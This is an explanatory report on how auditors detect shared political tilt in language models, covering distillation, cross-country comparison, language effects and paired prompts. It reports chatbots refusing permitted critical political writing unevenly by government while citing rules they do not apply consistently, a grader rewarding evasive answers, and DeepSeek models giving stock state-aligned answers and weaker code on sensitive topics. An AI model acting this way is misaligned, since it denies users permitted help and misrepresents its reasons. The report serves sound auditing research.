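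Anthropic acknowledges that the test mostly covers US politics, measures only one reply to one short request, and gives every topic the same weight. The paired design also needs two opposing sides, so it could easily miss a position that both American parties hold. If every model described a trade dispute from the American side, a Democratic request and a Republican one might receive equally good help, and the models would pass.

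A test that rewards equal treatment can also create a tilt. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) points out that a model focused on accuracy can look biased when the facts favour one side of a contested issue. If developers trained their models to remove that apparent bias, the models might all learn to make a weak case sound as good as a strong one.

The grader is another common element. Anthropic had other models repeat some of the grading, and in 92% of cases GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on whether a pair was even-handed. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The models may apply the instructions more consistently than people do. But models from rival companies would also agree if they overlooked the same things, and research on correlated errors suggests they might. The 92% is also less impressive than it sounds, because two graders who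 each passed nine pairs in ten at random would agree 82% of the time.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed although one of them, while neutral and seemingly helpful, didn't do what the user had asked. A developer that used GPT-5's grades in training would reward this kind of evasion. If its competitors used the same grader, their models could learn to evade in the same way.

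Nobody has shown that a common standard has given developers a shared tilt. OpenAI and Anthropic don't yet depend on a single measure, because OpenAI built its own evaluation to "test and train" its models. Anthropic runs its own test before each launch, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% on it and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Models that score high on Anthropic's test could still show a political lean on others, such as the Washington Post's.

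### Training on another model's answers

Distillation can turn one developer's tilt into a shared one. A "teacher" model answers a large number of questions, and a developer trains a "student" model to predict those answers word by word. The training reduces this quantity, added up over every word:

loss = −Σ log p(next word of the teacher's answer)

where p is the probability the student gives to that word. Nothing in the formula separates knowledge from slant. If the teacher's answers avoid a subject, the student lowers its loss by learning to avoid it too. Arbabi and Kerschbaum relied on this when they planted DeepSeek's tilt in a small Llama model.

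DeepSeek's own releases provide an example outside the laboratory. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected about 10,000 English prompts on subjects sensitive in China that DeepSeek-R1 censored but three American models did not flag as unsafe. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them. For the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China.

DeepSeek had also distilled R1 into smaller models, some based on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Meta's Llama, and these still avoided political topics. The Llama versions are better evidence of where the avoidance came from, because a Qwen model might have had the habit before DeepSeek trained it further. Meta does not have to follow China's content rules, and a Llama model was one of the three American models that did not object to the prompts, so the avoidance probably came from R1's answers.

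Arbabi and Kerschbaum, by contrast, found nothing unusual about R1 on Amazon's cloud. Both results can be right, because Naseh and colleagues kept only the prompts that R1 had censored. Their collection shows that the censorship occurs in the model itself and not just on DeepSeek's website, but it doesn't show how often ordinary questions would trigger it.

A student model can pick up a tilt even from answers that have nothing to do with politics. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained teacher models to have opposing value preferences, then trained student models only on the teachers' answers to ordinary tests, including WinoGrande, which tests everyday reasoning, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. All three student models shifted in their teachers' direction, even on value questions that the teachers' opinion training had not covered. The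 opinion training had changed which options the teachers chose much less on MMLU than on WinoGrande, but students trained on the MMLU answers still picked up the preferences. A company that trains its model on another model's answers might therefore copy some of that model's political tilt even if it removes every political conversation.

A student model's tilt can be stronger than its teacher's, so an auditor who knows the teacher's tilt can't assume that the student's is milder. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), researchers planted advertising for a made-up organisation in a teacher model, and the student inserted it more often than the teacher did on unfamiliar tasks. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that after distillation from a reasoning model, stereotyped answers to ordinary prompts rose from 4.9% to 10.5%, while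 leaks of private information mostly fell.

Comparing models with one another can hide a tilt that student models absorb from their teacher. Suppose a teacher has a tilt of +4 and three otherwise neutral students each absorb half of it, so all three score +2. The teacher deviates by +2 from the median of the other models, and each student deviates by 0, so the auditor would call the teacher biased and the students neutral.

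### Copying across borders

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of training on Claude's answers in violation of the company's terms. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and request records, but the statement does not include that evidence. The company also uses the accusation to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

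Most of the requests were about coding, reasoning and using software tools. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, Party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. If so, DeepSeek used an American model to strengthen a Chinese tilt, and copying from Claude did not make its models more like Claude on those subjects.

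No published test shows whether the three companies' models also picked up Claude's political leanings. MiniMax's and Kimi's low censorship scores in Frank's larger screen would be consistent with that, but both scored high in the smaller one. Their developers also train them to meet China's content rules, and that training could hide anything they had learned from Claude.

Developers in other countries also copy from Chinese ones. Anyone can download the Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, and Western companies build products on Chinese open-weight models. Developers may also copy a rival by accident, because people post chatbots' answers on the web, where developers can collect them for the next round of pretraining.

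An outside auditor often can't tell which models have learned from one another, as with the Google and Writer models that Kim and colleagues found made nearly identical mistakes. Anthropic could look for copying in its own account records, which outsiders can't see.

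## Whether comparing models from different countries restores diversity

If all the developers in one country have tilted their models the same way, an auditor can add models from another country to the comparison panel. Foreign developers answer to different officials and sell to different customers, so their models may not have the same tilt. In Liu and colleagues' study, for example, Qwen3.8 Max looked lenient beside the other Chinese models but strict beside the American ones.

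To see why this works, split the shared tilt into a worldwide part and a national part. When the auditor subtracts a foreign panel's median score from a domestic model's score, the worldwide part still cancels, but the national parts differ, which leaves

d = (home country's tilt − foreign country's tilt) + differences between individual models

A tilt that only one country's developers share now shows up as a gap.

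### Nineteen models describe 3,991 people

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, compared 19 models from eight countries. They thought direct political questions produce unstable answers, so they asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, without telling it why. In a new conversation, the same model rated each of its descriptions from "very negative" to "very positive". They repeated this in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. They also labelled each person with causes that person supported or opposed, such as the European Union or free markets.

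A spectrum from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism accounted for 55% of the variation in the ratings. Answers in English, French and Spanish were towards the progressive end, and two models built for Arabic speakers were at the far conservative end.

The researchers also compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models were much more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were more favorable to the leaders of China, Russia, North Korea and the Soviet Union, with a few exceptions. An auditor who tested only one of these groups would not have seen this contrast.

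Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with equality and the environment more than the other American models did, while Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's was more international in outlook, and Baidu's was more supportive of China and Russia. The results from a panel with one model per country would therefore depend on which models the auditor picked.

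The ratings date from late 2024, and each model graded its own writing, so a score reflects both how a model describes someone and how it interprets that description. Buyl and colleagues also decline to say which models are neutral, because they doubt that a neutral position exists. They see variety among models as healthy for a democracy and want regulators to prevent a few models from dominating. On that view, consulting foreign models is useful because it exposes the reader to more than one outlook, even if it never identifies a neutral one.

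### The language of the question

Comparing models from two countries can still mislead an auditor who asks every question in English. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, had two American and two Chinese models write letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues. They took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. Each model received 36,000 requests, half in English and half in Chinese, and another model classified each text as supportive, neutral or critical.

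Subtracting the share of critical texts from the share of supportive ones gives these results for the issues about China, in percentage points:

| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −22 | +13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 |
| Qwen3 | −14 | +28 |

In both English and Chinese, the Chinese models were more favourable to China than the American ones were. But GPT-4o-mini was more favourable in Chinese than either Chinese model was in English. The average gap between the two countries' models was 9 points in English and 24 in Chinese, so an English-only audit would have found little more than a third of the gap that appeared in Chinese.

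Lim and Röttger compared the influence of language and of the developer's country over all 60 issues using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of texts have the same mix of stances and increases the more the mixes differ. Changing the language produced an average divergence of 0.0663, and changing the developer's country produced 0.0559, a small but statistically significant difference. Language mattered more for many issues about China, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, while the developer's country mattered more for several issues about the United States, such as its economic policy and its influence in Latin America.

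Pan and Xu found that origin mattered much more than language, but their test included many refusals, and the four models here rarely refused. Origin and language may affect different parts of a model's behaviour.

Language can even reverse the ranking of models from one country. The Slovak think tank CEIAS describes a test of four Chinese models in CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). The tester asked the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries other than China and counted how often China's official positions displaced the country in question. Asked how Australia views the international order, for instance, Kimi K2.5 spent one sentence on Australia and then described China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. These are the rates for the ten most sensitive topics:

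| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |

GLM-5 looks like the safest of the four models in English, and Qwen 3.5 looks by far the safest in Mandarin. The tester asked each question only once per language and used a reselling service to access the models, so other versions of the same models might behave differently.

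### A gap is a distance, not a position

Suppose one country's models lean +2 towards some government and another country's lean −1. The gap between them is 3 and their average is 0.5, but neither number tells the auditor where neutral is. Other positions would produce the same gap:

| Country A | Country B | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| +3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| +5 | +2 | 3 | 3.5 |

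In the second row, country B's models are neutral, so the whole gap comes from the tilt in country A's models. In the third, both countries' models lean the same way. An auditor who sees only the gap can't tell these cases apart.

The midpoint is neutral only if the two countries lean equally far in opposite directions, and nothing ensures that they do. The midpoint also depends on which models the auditor includes. Adding a second model from country A to the panel in the first row raises the average from 0.5 to 1, although no model has changed.

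A score of zero in Lim and Röttger's study does not mark a neutral position. In English, all four models wrote more texts that were critical of China than texts that were supportive. The models may lean against China, or the result may reflect the list of issues, which includes cyber-espionage and the fentanyl trade, where a fair text might well be critical.

An auditor can measure position as well as distance when the test supplies a zero of its own. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave models short stories about invented incidents between real countries, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. Each country appeared in both roles, so a model that judged only the conduct would favour neither. The score is

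ln(probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country)

so 0 means even odds and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour.

They tested seven small open-weight models from seven developers, before and after post-training. In six of the seven, post-training moved the score in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. All three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. But the Chinese models ended up in very different places:

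| Chinese model | Score after post-training |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | +0.17 |
| GLM-4 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.72 |

Only Qwen clearly favoured China, at odds of about 18 to 1. Judging by the published ranges, all three Western models scored below −0.8. An auditor who compared GLM-4 only with those three would call it pro-China, even though its score was the closest to zero of the seven models.

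This zero is open to dispute, since a model might reasonably consider a country's real record when judging an invented incident. The measurements are also rough. Only 31 of the 79 stories produced answers consistent enough for the main analysis, and the French model, Mistral 7B, seldom gave one of the two permitted answers in English.

### Few countries, many causes

Even a well-measured gap between two countries' models does not show what caused it. The laws a developer follows, the text it trains on, its users' language and the market it sells to all tend to vary with its country. Buyl and colleagues give the example of YandexGPT, a Russian model that supports only Russian and English. Its training data probably contains a larger share of Russian text than that of a model supporting many languages, so it might reflect Russian opinion more strongly even if Russia had no rules about AI. Lim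 and Röttger likewise say that their findings about origin are only descriptive.

Comparing developers within one country holds the law roughly constant. Alibaba and Baidu face the same content rules, and Buyl and colleagues suggest that their models differ because Baidu builds for the Chinese market while Alibaba also wants to do well abroad. Comparing versions of the same model can separate the effects of different training stages. Six of the seven models that Bladon and Bent tested were close to neutral before post-training, which suggests that training text alone did not produce the lean. But Ceron and colleagues found that most models already showed their stances on policy issues before post-training. The two studies covered different subjects, and Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a forced choice may not reveal an untuned model's lean.

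More models would not solve the problem, because few countries build leading ones. Suppose an auditor tests m developers in each of k countries. Let C be the variance of the national tilts and D the variance of the developers' own tilts. If all these tilts are independent, the variance of the panel's average is

C/k + D/(km)

Adding developers from the same countries shrinks only the second part. If C and D are both 1, four developers in each of two countries give 0.63, and a hundred in each give 0.51. Eight developers from eight countries give 0.25, so they help more than two hundred from two countries. A worldwide tilt would remain no matter how many countries were included.

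Statistical tests have the same limit. Liu and colleagues tested four models from each country, so the p-value could not have been lower than 1/70, or about 0.014, even if every Chinese model had scored above every American one. That result would be good evidence that the two groups differ, but not that a national law made them differ. A test of a claim about laws has to compare countries rather than models, and two countries can be labelled in only two ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/2. To get below 0.05, a researcher would need at least seven countries with comparable developers, for example three with a content mandate and four without, a split that can be made in 35 ways.

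Buyl and colleagues covered models from eight countries, but several of those countries' models are small or aimed at a regional market. They point out that the United States and China receive the vast majority of AI funding. Models from these two countries also dominate frontier development.

### A tilt that crosses borders

Comparing models from different countries does not help against a tilt they all share. The best evidence of such a tilt comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which tested ten models from five American developers and one Chinese developer. The Board chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that permit it (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

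In each place, the testers picked four targets, such as a named leader and the government as a whole. They made seven kinds of request about each target and repeated every request five times, which produced 13,524 usable responses. Two kinds of request asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The gap that Osmonbekov described comes from these two kinds, which the models refused 14% of the time when the government permits criticism and 34% of the time when it punishes criticism. The testers sent every request in English from Australia.

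The Board gives both rates for eight of the ten models:

| Model | Developer's country | Criticism permitted | Criticism punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 16% refused | 59% refused |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | US | 0% | 0% |
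| Grok 4 Fast | US | 0% | 0% |

An auditor can see the tilt only by comparing each model's answers about one group of governments with its answers about the other. In the last column, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick all refused 30% of the requests, so an auditor who looked only at that column would see no gap after adding American models to a Chinese panel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would look more censored than either DeepSeek model.

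A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to whether it has the tilt. GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for both groups, and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing. Google made both Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, whose results differed widely. A user whose chatbot would not write the flyer could have got it by switching to another American model, or even another from the same company.

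The models often explained their refusals with general rules that they did not follow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Saudi Arabia's crown prince, and in one refusal said it could not criticise him "or any other specific political leader". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III.

These refusals don't show that the models favour repressive governments, because a refusal to write a flyer could reflect either concern for the user's safety or admiration for the king of Thailand. The testers also asked for yes-or-no opinions, which the models refused to give 41% of the time for both groups. When the models did answer, they more often told the user to support a government that permits criticism than one that punishes it. They also more often said there was no good reason to join a protest against a government that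 punishes criticism, but 57% of those answers mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% for the other group. Liu and colleagues likewise found that American models refused more requests to organise people when the setting was China.

Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. It permits criticism, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of those that punish criticism. The two Claude models had the largest differences:

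| Model | Other four permissive places | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.5% refused | 82.5% refused |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.5% | 47.5% |

(The Board also lists Taiwan rates for the other models, but several contradict the totals in its text, apparently because some rows have the wrong labels.)

The refusals to criticise Taiwan's president fit better with a habit of avoiding anything related to a sensitive dispute than with Chinese influence, because they protect a politician whom Beijing opposes. The Board does not offer an explanation for the Taiwan result.

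The Oversight Board also doesn't name a cause for the overall pattern. It lists biases in training data, the effects of post-training and deliberate restrictions as possibilities, alone or together, and says that its test can't distinguish between them. The Associated Press article *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* reports that several AI companies did not immediately respond to questions about the study.

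Still, the pattern is unlikely to be chance. This kind of test can cover many countries because a model can be asked about far more countries than build models. If ten places are ranked by refusal rate, only two of the 252 ways to divide them into two groups of five separate the groups as well as the Board's division did. However, the Board deliberately chose well-known examples of restrictive governments, so a wider selection might show a weaker pattern.

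### Borrowed diversity

A panel of models can look more international than it is. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have become competitive on the world market, although early critics expected censorship to hold their models back abroad. Because many of these models are open-weight, a company in another country can download one, train it further and sell it under its own name. An auditor who sorts models by the seller's headquarters would then count a model built on a Chinese one as French or American.

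One example is the GLM model that Mistral offers, in which Mendès France found propaganda and refusals. Another is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity released in February 2025 after training DeepSeek-R1 further to answer questions the original avoided.

How much of a tilt such retuning removes depends partly on which version of the model the company starts with. Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 in Bladon and Bent's test before Alibaba's post-training and +2.91 afterwards. A foreign company that built on the earlier version would avoid most of that lean, except for any the test didn't detect, while one that started with the finished chatbot would have to train the lean away.

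Retuning works best on subjects the company thought to include. Retuning a model on questions about Tiananmen and Taiwan would not necessarily change how it answers a question about human rights in Estonia, a subject on which CEIAS found that DeepSeek could also switch to Chinese official positions. Some effects may lie outside politics, and a company that checked only political answers would miss them. CEIAS cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Mentioning a politically sensitive subject, such as saying the code was for use in Tibet, made severe flaws up to 50% more likely.

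A retuned model can also keep the original's ordinary mistakes, so testing products from five countries may be little more useful than testing one if all five were built on the same Chinese model. Before counting countries, the auditor should find out which model each product was built on and at what stage of training, though sellers do not always publish this.

### Who can make the comparison

Comparing models from different countries helps researchers and people in open countries most. An auditor in London can put the same question to American, Chinese and French models in an afternoon, but someone in a country that blocks foreign chatbots may have only domestic ones to choose from. If those all lean the same way, the user sees them agree, and an audit published abroad may be blocked too. The people most exposed to a national tilt therefore have the least access to a comparison.

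Open-weight models narrow this difference a little, because anyone who can download one can run it without the developer's website. But the strongest open-weight models need expensive hardware, and a small model that runs on a laptop knows less. Using an open-weight model to get around the rules may also be risky.

Even where foreign chatbots are legal, most people have little reason to ask several of them an everyday question. They may not even choose the model they use, since the maker of a bank's customer service tool or a school's writing assistant chooses it for them. The Oversight Board warns that a restriction in the underlying model can carry over into every product built on it. The maker of such a product can discover the restriction before release by comparing the model with foreign ones, but this doesn't help users who never hear the result.

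### Favourable by whose standard?

When auditors find a gap between two countries' models, they tend to describe one side as biased. Ozerov, for example, ranks "pro-China" models from a Western liberal-democratic standpoint. A Chinese official could use the same answers to rank American models as anti-China, and the gap would be just as large. The Oversight Board's study also has a standpoint, because it relies on international human rights law and on ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation. Its finding that refusals rise from 14% to 34% doesn't depend on that standpoint, but its judgement that the rise is a problem does.

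Many questions have documented answers that people can check whatever their politics. A reader who admires the Communist Party and a reader who detests it can both check whether a chatbot's answer about Liu Xiaobo mentions his Nobel Peace Prize and his death in custody. Both can also reject the answer in Pan and Xu's study that called him a Japanese scientist.

Relevance is also independent of politics. In the CEIAS test, an answer to a question about Australia was relevant if it was about Australia, however kind or harsh it was. Harsh criticism of the United States counted as a proper answer to a question about the United States unless it borrowed Beijing's framing. An AI model scored the answers, and it could have misidentified Beijing's framing.

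Testing models on facts does not entirely remove the auditor's standpoint, because someone has to choose which facts to test. An auditor who tests only events that embarrass China would find omissions by Chinese models but might miss those by American models. The auditor can reduce this problem by including events that embarrass other governments and letting people from different countries propose them.

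When a dispute is over interpretation, an auditor can measure how close a model is to each side's account without declaring either correct. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) gave models neutral descriptions of historical events, along with conflicting American, British, Soviet and Chinese views of them. The models favoured particular national accounts, and simple instructions to avoid bias had little effect.

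## Tests that can find a tilt every developer shares

Adding foreign models to a comparison panel helps only if they tilt differently from the home models. An auditor who suspects that every available model has the same tilt must compare a model with something other than another model, or with itself under changed conditions. Such comparisons can find a shared tilt, but they can also miss some.

### What a difference can show

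Suppose an auditor compares a model's answers in two conditions, A and B, such as two languages or two versions of a prompt. The measured difference is

(tilt in A − tilt in B) + (difference a neutral model would show)

If a neutral model should answer equally favourably in both conditions, the difference between a model's answers shows only how much its tilts in the two conditions differ. A tilt common to both conditions cancels, just as a tilt common to every model cancels when an auditor compares models. A small difference can therefore mean that the model is neutral in both conditions or that it leans equally far in the same direction in both.

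The language test can understate a tilt that appears in both languages. In the updated test by Waight and colleagues, a model scores 0.5 if the AI judges pick its Chinese and English answers as more favourable equally often. DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers about China were already strongly favourable, so its score of 0.59 on those questions made its tilt look small. According to *Model Audit*, the English answers described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy" and its legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". Messing, one of the researchers, checked some of them and thinks the model was repeating state media's talking points.

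To compare models as well as languages, the researchers ran a kind of tournament, which they describe in *Cross-Model Audit*. Each of the nine models entered twice, once in Chinese and once in English. Its answers faced those of two other models in the same language, on 828 questions about six countries. The researchers combined these contests with the earlier ones between each model's Chinese and English answers, then gave each of the 18 entrants a score such that

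P(A's answer is more favourable than B's) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the two entrants' scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China model in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. At odds of 40 to 1, it would give the more favourable answer about 98% of the time.

The tournament revealed DeepSeek V4 Pro's tilt because the other models did not lean as far. Its scores only show how the models compare with each other, since raising every score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged and the researchers set the scores to add up to zero. If all nine models had praised China as warmly as DeepSeek V4 Pro did in both languages, neither the language test nor the tournament would have found anything unusual.

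### An invented country

Suppose five developers in one country each offer a chatbot. On a scale from −5 (most critical) to +5 (most favorable), where 0 is neutral, every chatbot's answers about the country's government score +3, whether the user writes in the national language or in English. Their answers about other governments score 0. Text from state media tilted the models by +1, and a later government content mandate added +2. The citizens' answers about their government average +2.

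| Test | What the auditor compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-model comparison | Each chatbot with the other four | 0 |
| Documented facts | Answers with the record | Errors and omissions that favour the government, but no score for tone |
| Human answers (citizens) | Chatbots with the country's people | +1 |
| Human answers (balanced panel) | Chatbots with people whose answers average 0 | +3 |
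| Paired prompts | Own government with a foreign one | +3 |
| Languages | National language with English | 0 |
| Before and after the mandate | Older versions with newer ones | +2 |
| Controlled training | A small model with and without state media text | +1 |
| Internal activity | Patterns inside a model on different questions | A lead to follow, but no score |

Only two of the tests give the full +3. One depends on the human panel averaging 0, and the other on the chatbots being neutral about the foreign government. The auditor could not be sure of either beforehand.

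### Facts and people as the standard

An auditor who checks answers against documented facts, as Pan and Xu did, can find a tilt that every model shares, because the standard does not come from the models. In August 2026, NewsGuard tested seven Chinese chatbots on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts. The chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026).

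All ten claims favoured China, so a chatbot that accepts whatever a question assumes could fail as often as one that favours Beijing. NewsGuard gave the same claims to ten Western chatbots, which helps show how hard the claims were to debunk. To tell gullibility from bias, an auditor could add ten false claims that make China look bad. A gullible chatbot would accept both sets, while a biased one would accept mainly the claims that favour China.

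Checking facts also misses a tilt in tone or emphasis. In the invented country, a chatbot could list every government scandal correctly and still spend most of its answer on new hospitals.

Human answers can serve as the standard for questions that have no documented answer. Cheng and colleagues' study of flattery found a tilt common to the industry because it compared the models with people. But people have tilts too, so if the auditor in the invented country uses its citizens as the standard, the audit misses two of the three points.

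A panel with equal numbers of government supporters and critics might do better, though it might not average 0. Supporters and critics can disagree about the prime minister and still agree about a border dispute, so both might approve of an answer that takes their country's side. The auditor could add people from the other side of the border, which would make the assumption easier to see, but somebody would still have to decide how many people from each country to include.

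### Changing one element of the prompt

A paired-prompt test needs only one model and doesn't require agreement on the facts. The tilt it can find depends on what changes between the two prompts. Swapping the government named in the prompt can reveal favouritism towards the developer's own state, while swapping the user's stated politics can reveal flattery.

In the invented country, swapping the home government for a foreign one gives +3 because the chatbots are neutral about foreign governments. If they leaned +3 towards every government, the result would be 0.

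A third version of the prompt can help explain a gap. In Liu and colleagues' study, the Chinese models' refusal rates for foreign democracies and for invented towns were within 10 percentage points of each other, and a statistical test confirmed this (p = 0.004). Naming a real foreign country therefore had little effect, so the extra refusals of requests set in China came from naming China. A model can be too strict about all three settings, so its refusal rate for invented towns is not a neutral baseline.

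A similar test is to ask a model the same question in two languages and compare the answers. This works best for finding a tilt that the model learned from text in one language. It misses the tilt in the invented country, where the chatbots lean equally far in both languages.

A test can also miss a gap between languages because of the kind of question it asks. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, had six models rate the acceptability of acts such as bribery and tax evasion in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. The idea was that people who live with corrupt officials may write about bribes more tolerantly, and that models may learn this tolerance from text in those people's language. When a question stated the problem outright, as in paying an official informally for a permit, the ratings did not vary significantly more between languages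 than for questions about private life.

The answers varied more when the situation was ambiguous, but the direct comparison between ambiguous and explicit questions fell just short of significance (p = 0.086), so this is only weak evidence. Still, an auditor who asks "Is bribery acceptable?" in nine languages might get similar answers in all of them and miss a difference that an ordinary story would reveal.

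Danish and Chinese answers were nearly the same, although Denmark and China were further apart than any other pair in the sample on measures of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom. This may be because the models lean towards Western values in both languages. Haslett and colleagues, whom Powdthavee cites, found that leading models, including Chinese ones, gave moral answers in Mandarin that were closer to the views of Western populations than to those of Chinese people. Only comparing the models' answers with people's views would reveal such a lean.

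### When a difference may be fair

The main objection to paired prompts is that a neutral model may have good reason to treat the two requests differently. For example, a careful assistant might hold back on helping with a strike in Guangzhou because the police could arrest its organiser. Suppose protesters in the invented country face a similar danger, and a neutral model would be 2 points more guarded about helping them. The auditor would then measure a tilt of +5, which is 2 points too high.

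One way to test whether concern for protesters explains a model's refusals is to compare its responses across governments that all punish critics. The Oversight Board asked models for protest flyers against several such leaders, five times each. Llama 4 Maverick refused every request about Xi Jinping and the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. It wrote all five flyers against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and four of five against Saudi Arabia's crown prince. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote all five against Erdoğan but refused four of five against the crown prince. Concern for protesters does not easily explain these differences.

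An auditor could also keep the government the same and vary the danger to the user. The request might come from an exile planning a lawful protest in Brisbane in one version and from a resident of Beijing in the other. The prompt should state the user's location, since the model may not otherwise have it. A model that refuses because the user could be arrested should help the exile more. If it refuses both users equally often, danger to the user is a poor explanation for the refusals.

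Whether a request supports or opposes the government gives further evidence. In Liu and colleagues' study, the US models refused to help with solo tasks equally often whether or not the task opposed the government, but when the user wanted to organise others, opposing the government raised refusals by about 14 percentage points. This fits a concern about arrest fairly well. The Chinese models were about 18 points more likely to refuse even solo tasks if they opposed the government, and they often refused to help organise the government's supporters. Danger could still explain some of this, because the police may break up an unapproved rally whatever it supports.

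The response a model gives instead of the flyer may be more revealing. A model that declines for safety reasons can explain the risk and suggest something less dangerous while still acknowledging that there may be reasons to protest. When the Oversight Board asked for opinions, both DeepSeek models said people should not protest against Chinese authorities whenever they answered. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes said there were good reasons to protest against the Saudi crown prince or the Thai king, although such protests are dangerous too. It gave favourable answers about Turkey's leaders only 2% of the time. Danger to protesters can't explain why its answers about China were so different.

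The Board warns that models' stated reasons are an unreliable guide to why they refused, but the evidence as a whole suggests that concern about danger accounts for much of the gap in the US models and less of it in the Chinese ones.

### Before and after a rule

An auditor who suspects that a rule caused a tilt would naturally compare models from before and after the rule. In the invented country, this comparison gives +2, the mandate's contribution, because the older +1 is present in both versions and cancels out.

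The comparison assumes that nothing else changed, which is seldom true when each new version has different training data and a different design. A group of developers outside the rule can help, because the auditor can subtract their change as well:

effect of the rule = (change in models under the rule) − (change in other models)

Suppose models everywhere became 0.5 points more favourable to governments over the same period. The home models would then rise by 2.5 points and the others by 0.5, and the difference is the correct answer of 2. This calculation fails if the other developers also start to follow the rule, for instance because they want to sell in that country.

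Timing can hide the effect too. If the five developers learn about the mandate early and make three quarters of the changes before it takes effect, an auditor who measures from the official date will find +0.5 instead of +2. The earlier measurement should come from before the rule became public. Companies withdraw old models, so this usually requires someone to have saved the models' answers without knowing they would matter. Pan and Xu had only one Chinese model from before China's 2023 rules to compare with later ones. Open-weight models are easier to test afterwards because anyone can keep a copy.

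### Training a model on the suspect text

Controlled training gives stronger evidence about causes, because the researcher decides what differs between two copies of a model. Waight and colleagues used it to show that training on official Chinese text could tilt a copy of Llama.

In the invented country, the same experiment would find the +1 that came from state media, provided a small model reacts to the text as a commercial one does. It would miss the +2 that developers added in post-training because of the mandate. It would also miss any tilt the original model already had, because that tilt would be in every copy and would cancel out.

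The reverse experiment would remove the influence of state media from a finished commercial model. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that this is hard to do without damaging the model.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. In principle, this could show that a model has information it leaves out of its answers, even if every other model leaves it out too.

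Researchers usually rely again on a contrast like Frank's, between sensitive and ordinary questions, so they must already know which subjects are sensitive. A tilt that affects every question equally would not show up. Finding a pattern also does not prove that it causes the slanted answers.

As of late 2026, these tools are useful for finding leads but not reliable enough to show that a model is neutral, or to prove a tilt without other evidence. In Frank's study, removing the pattern behind the refusals barely increased the number of accurate answers. An auditor who finds a suspicious pattern should follow up with a paired-prompt test on the subject.

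Outsiders can sometimes learn what a model can do without looking inside it. Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify requests instead of helping with them. The three models that never refused this task correctly labelled 95% of the requests for one-person political criticism as not involving organising others. The models could therefore distinguish individual criticism from organising, though they refused many requests for such criticism when asked for help.

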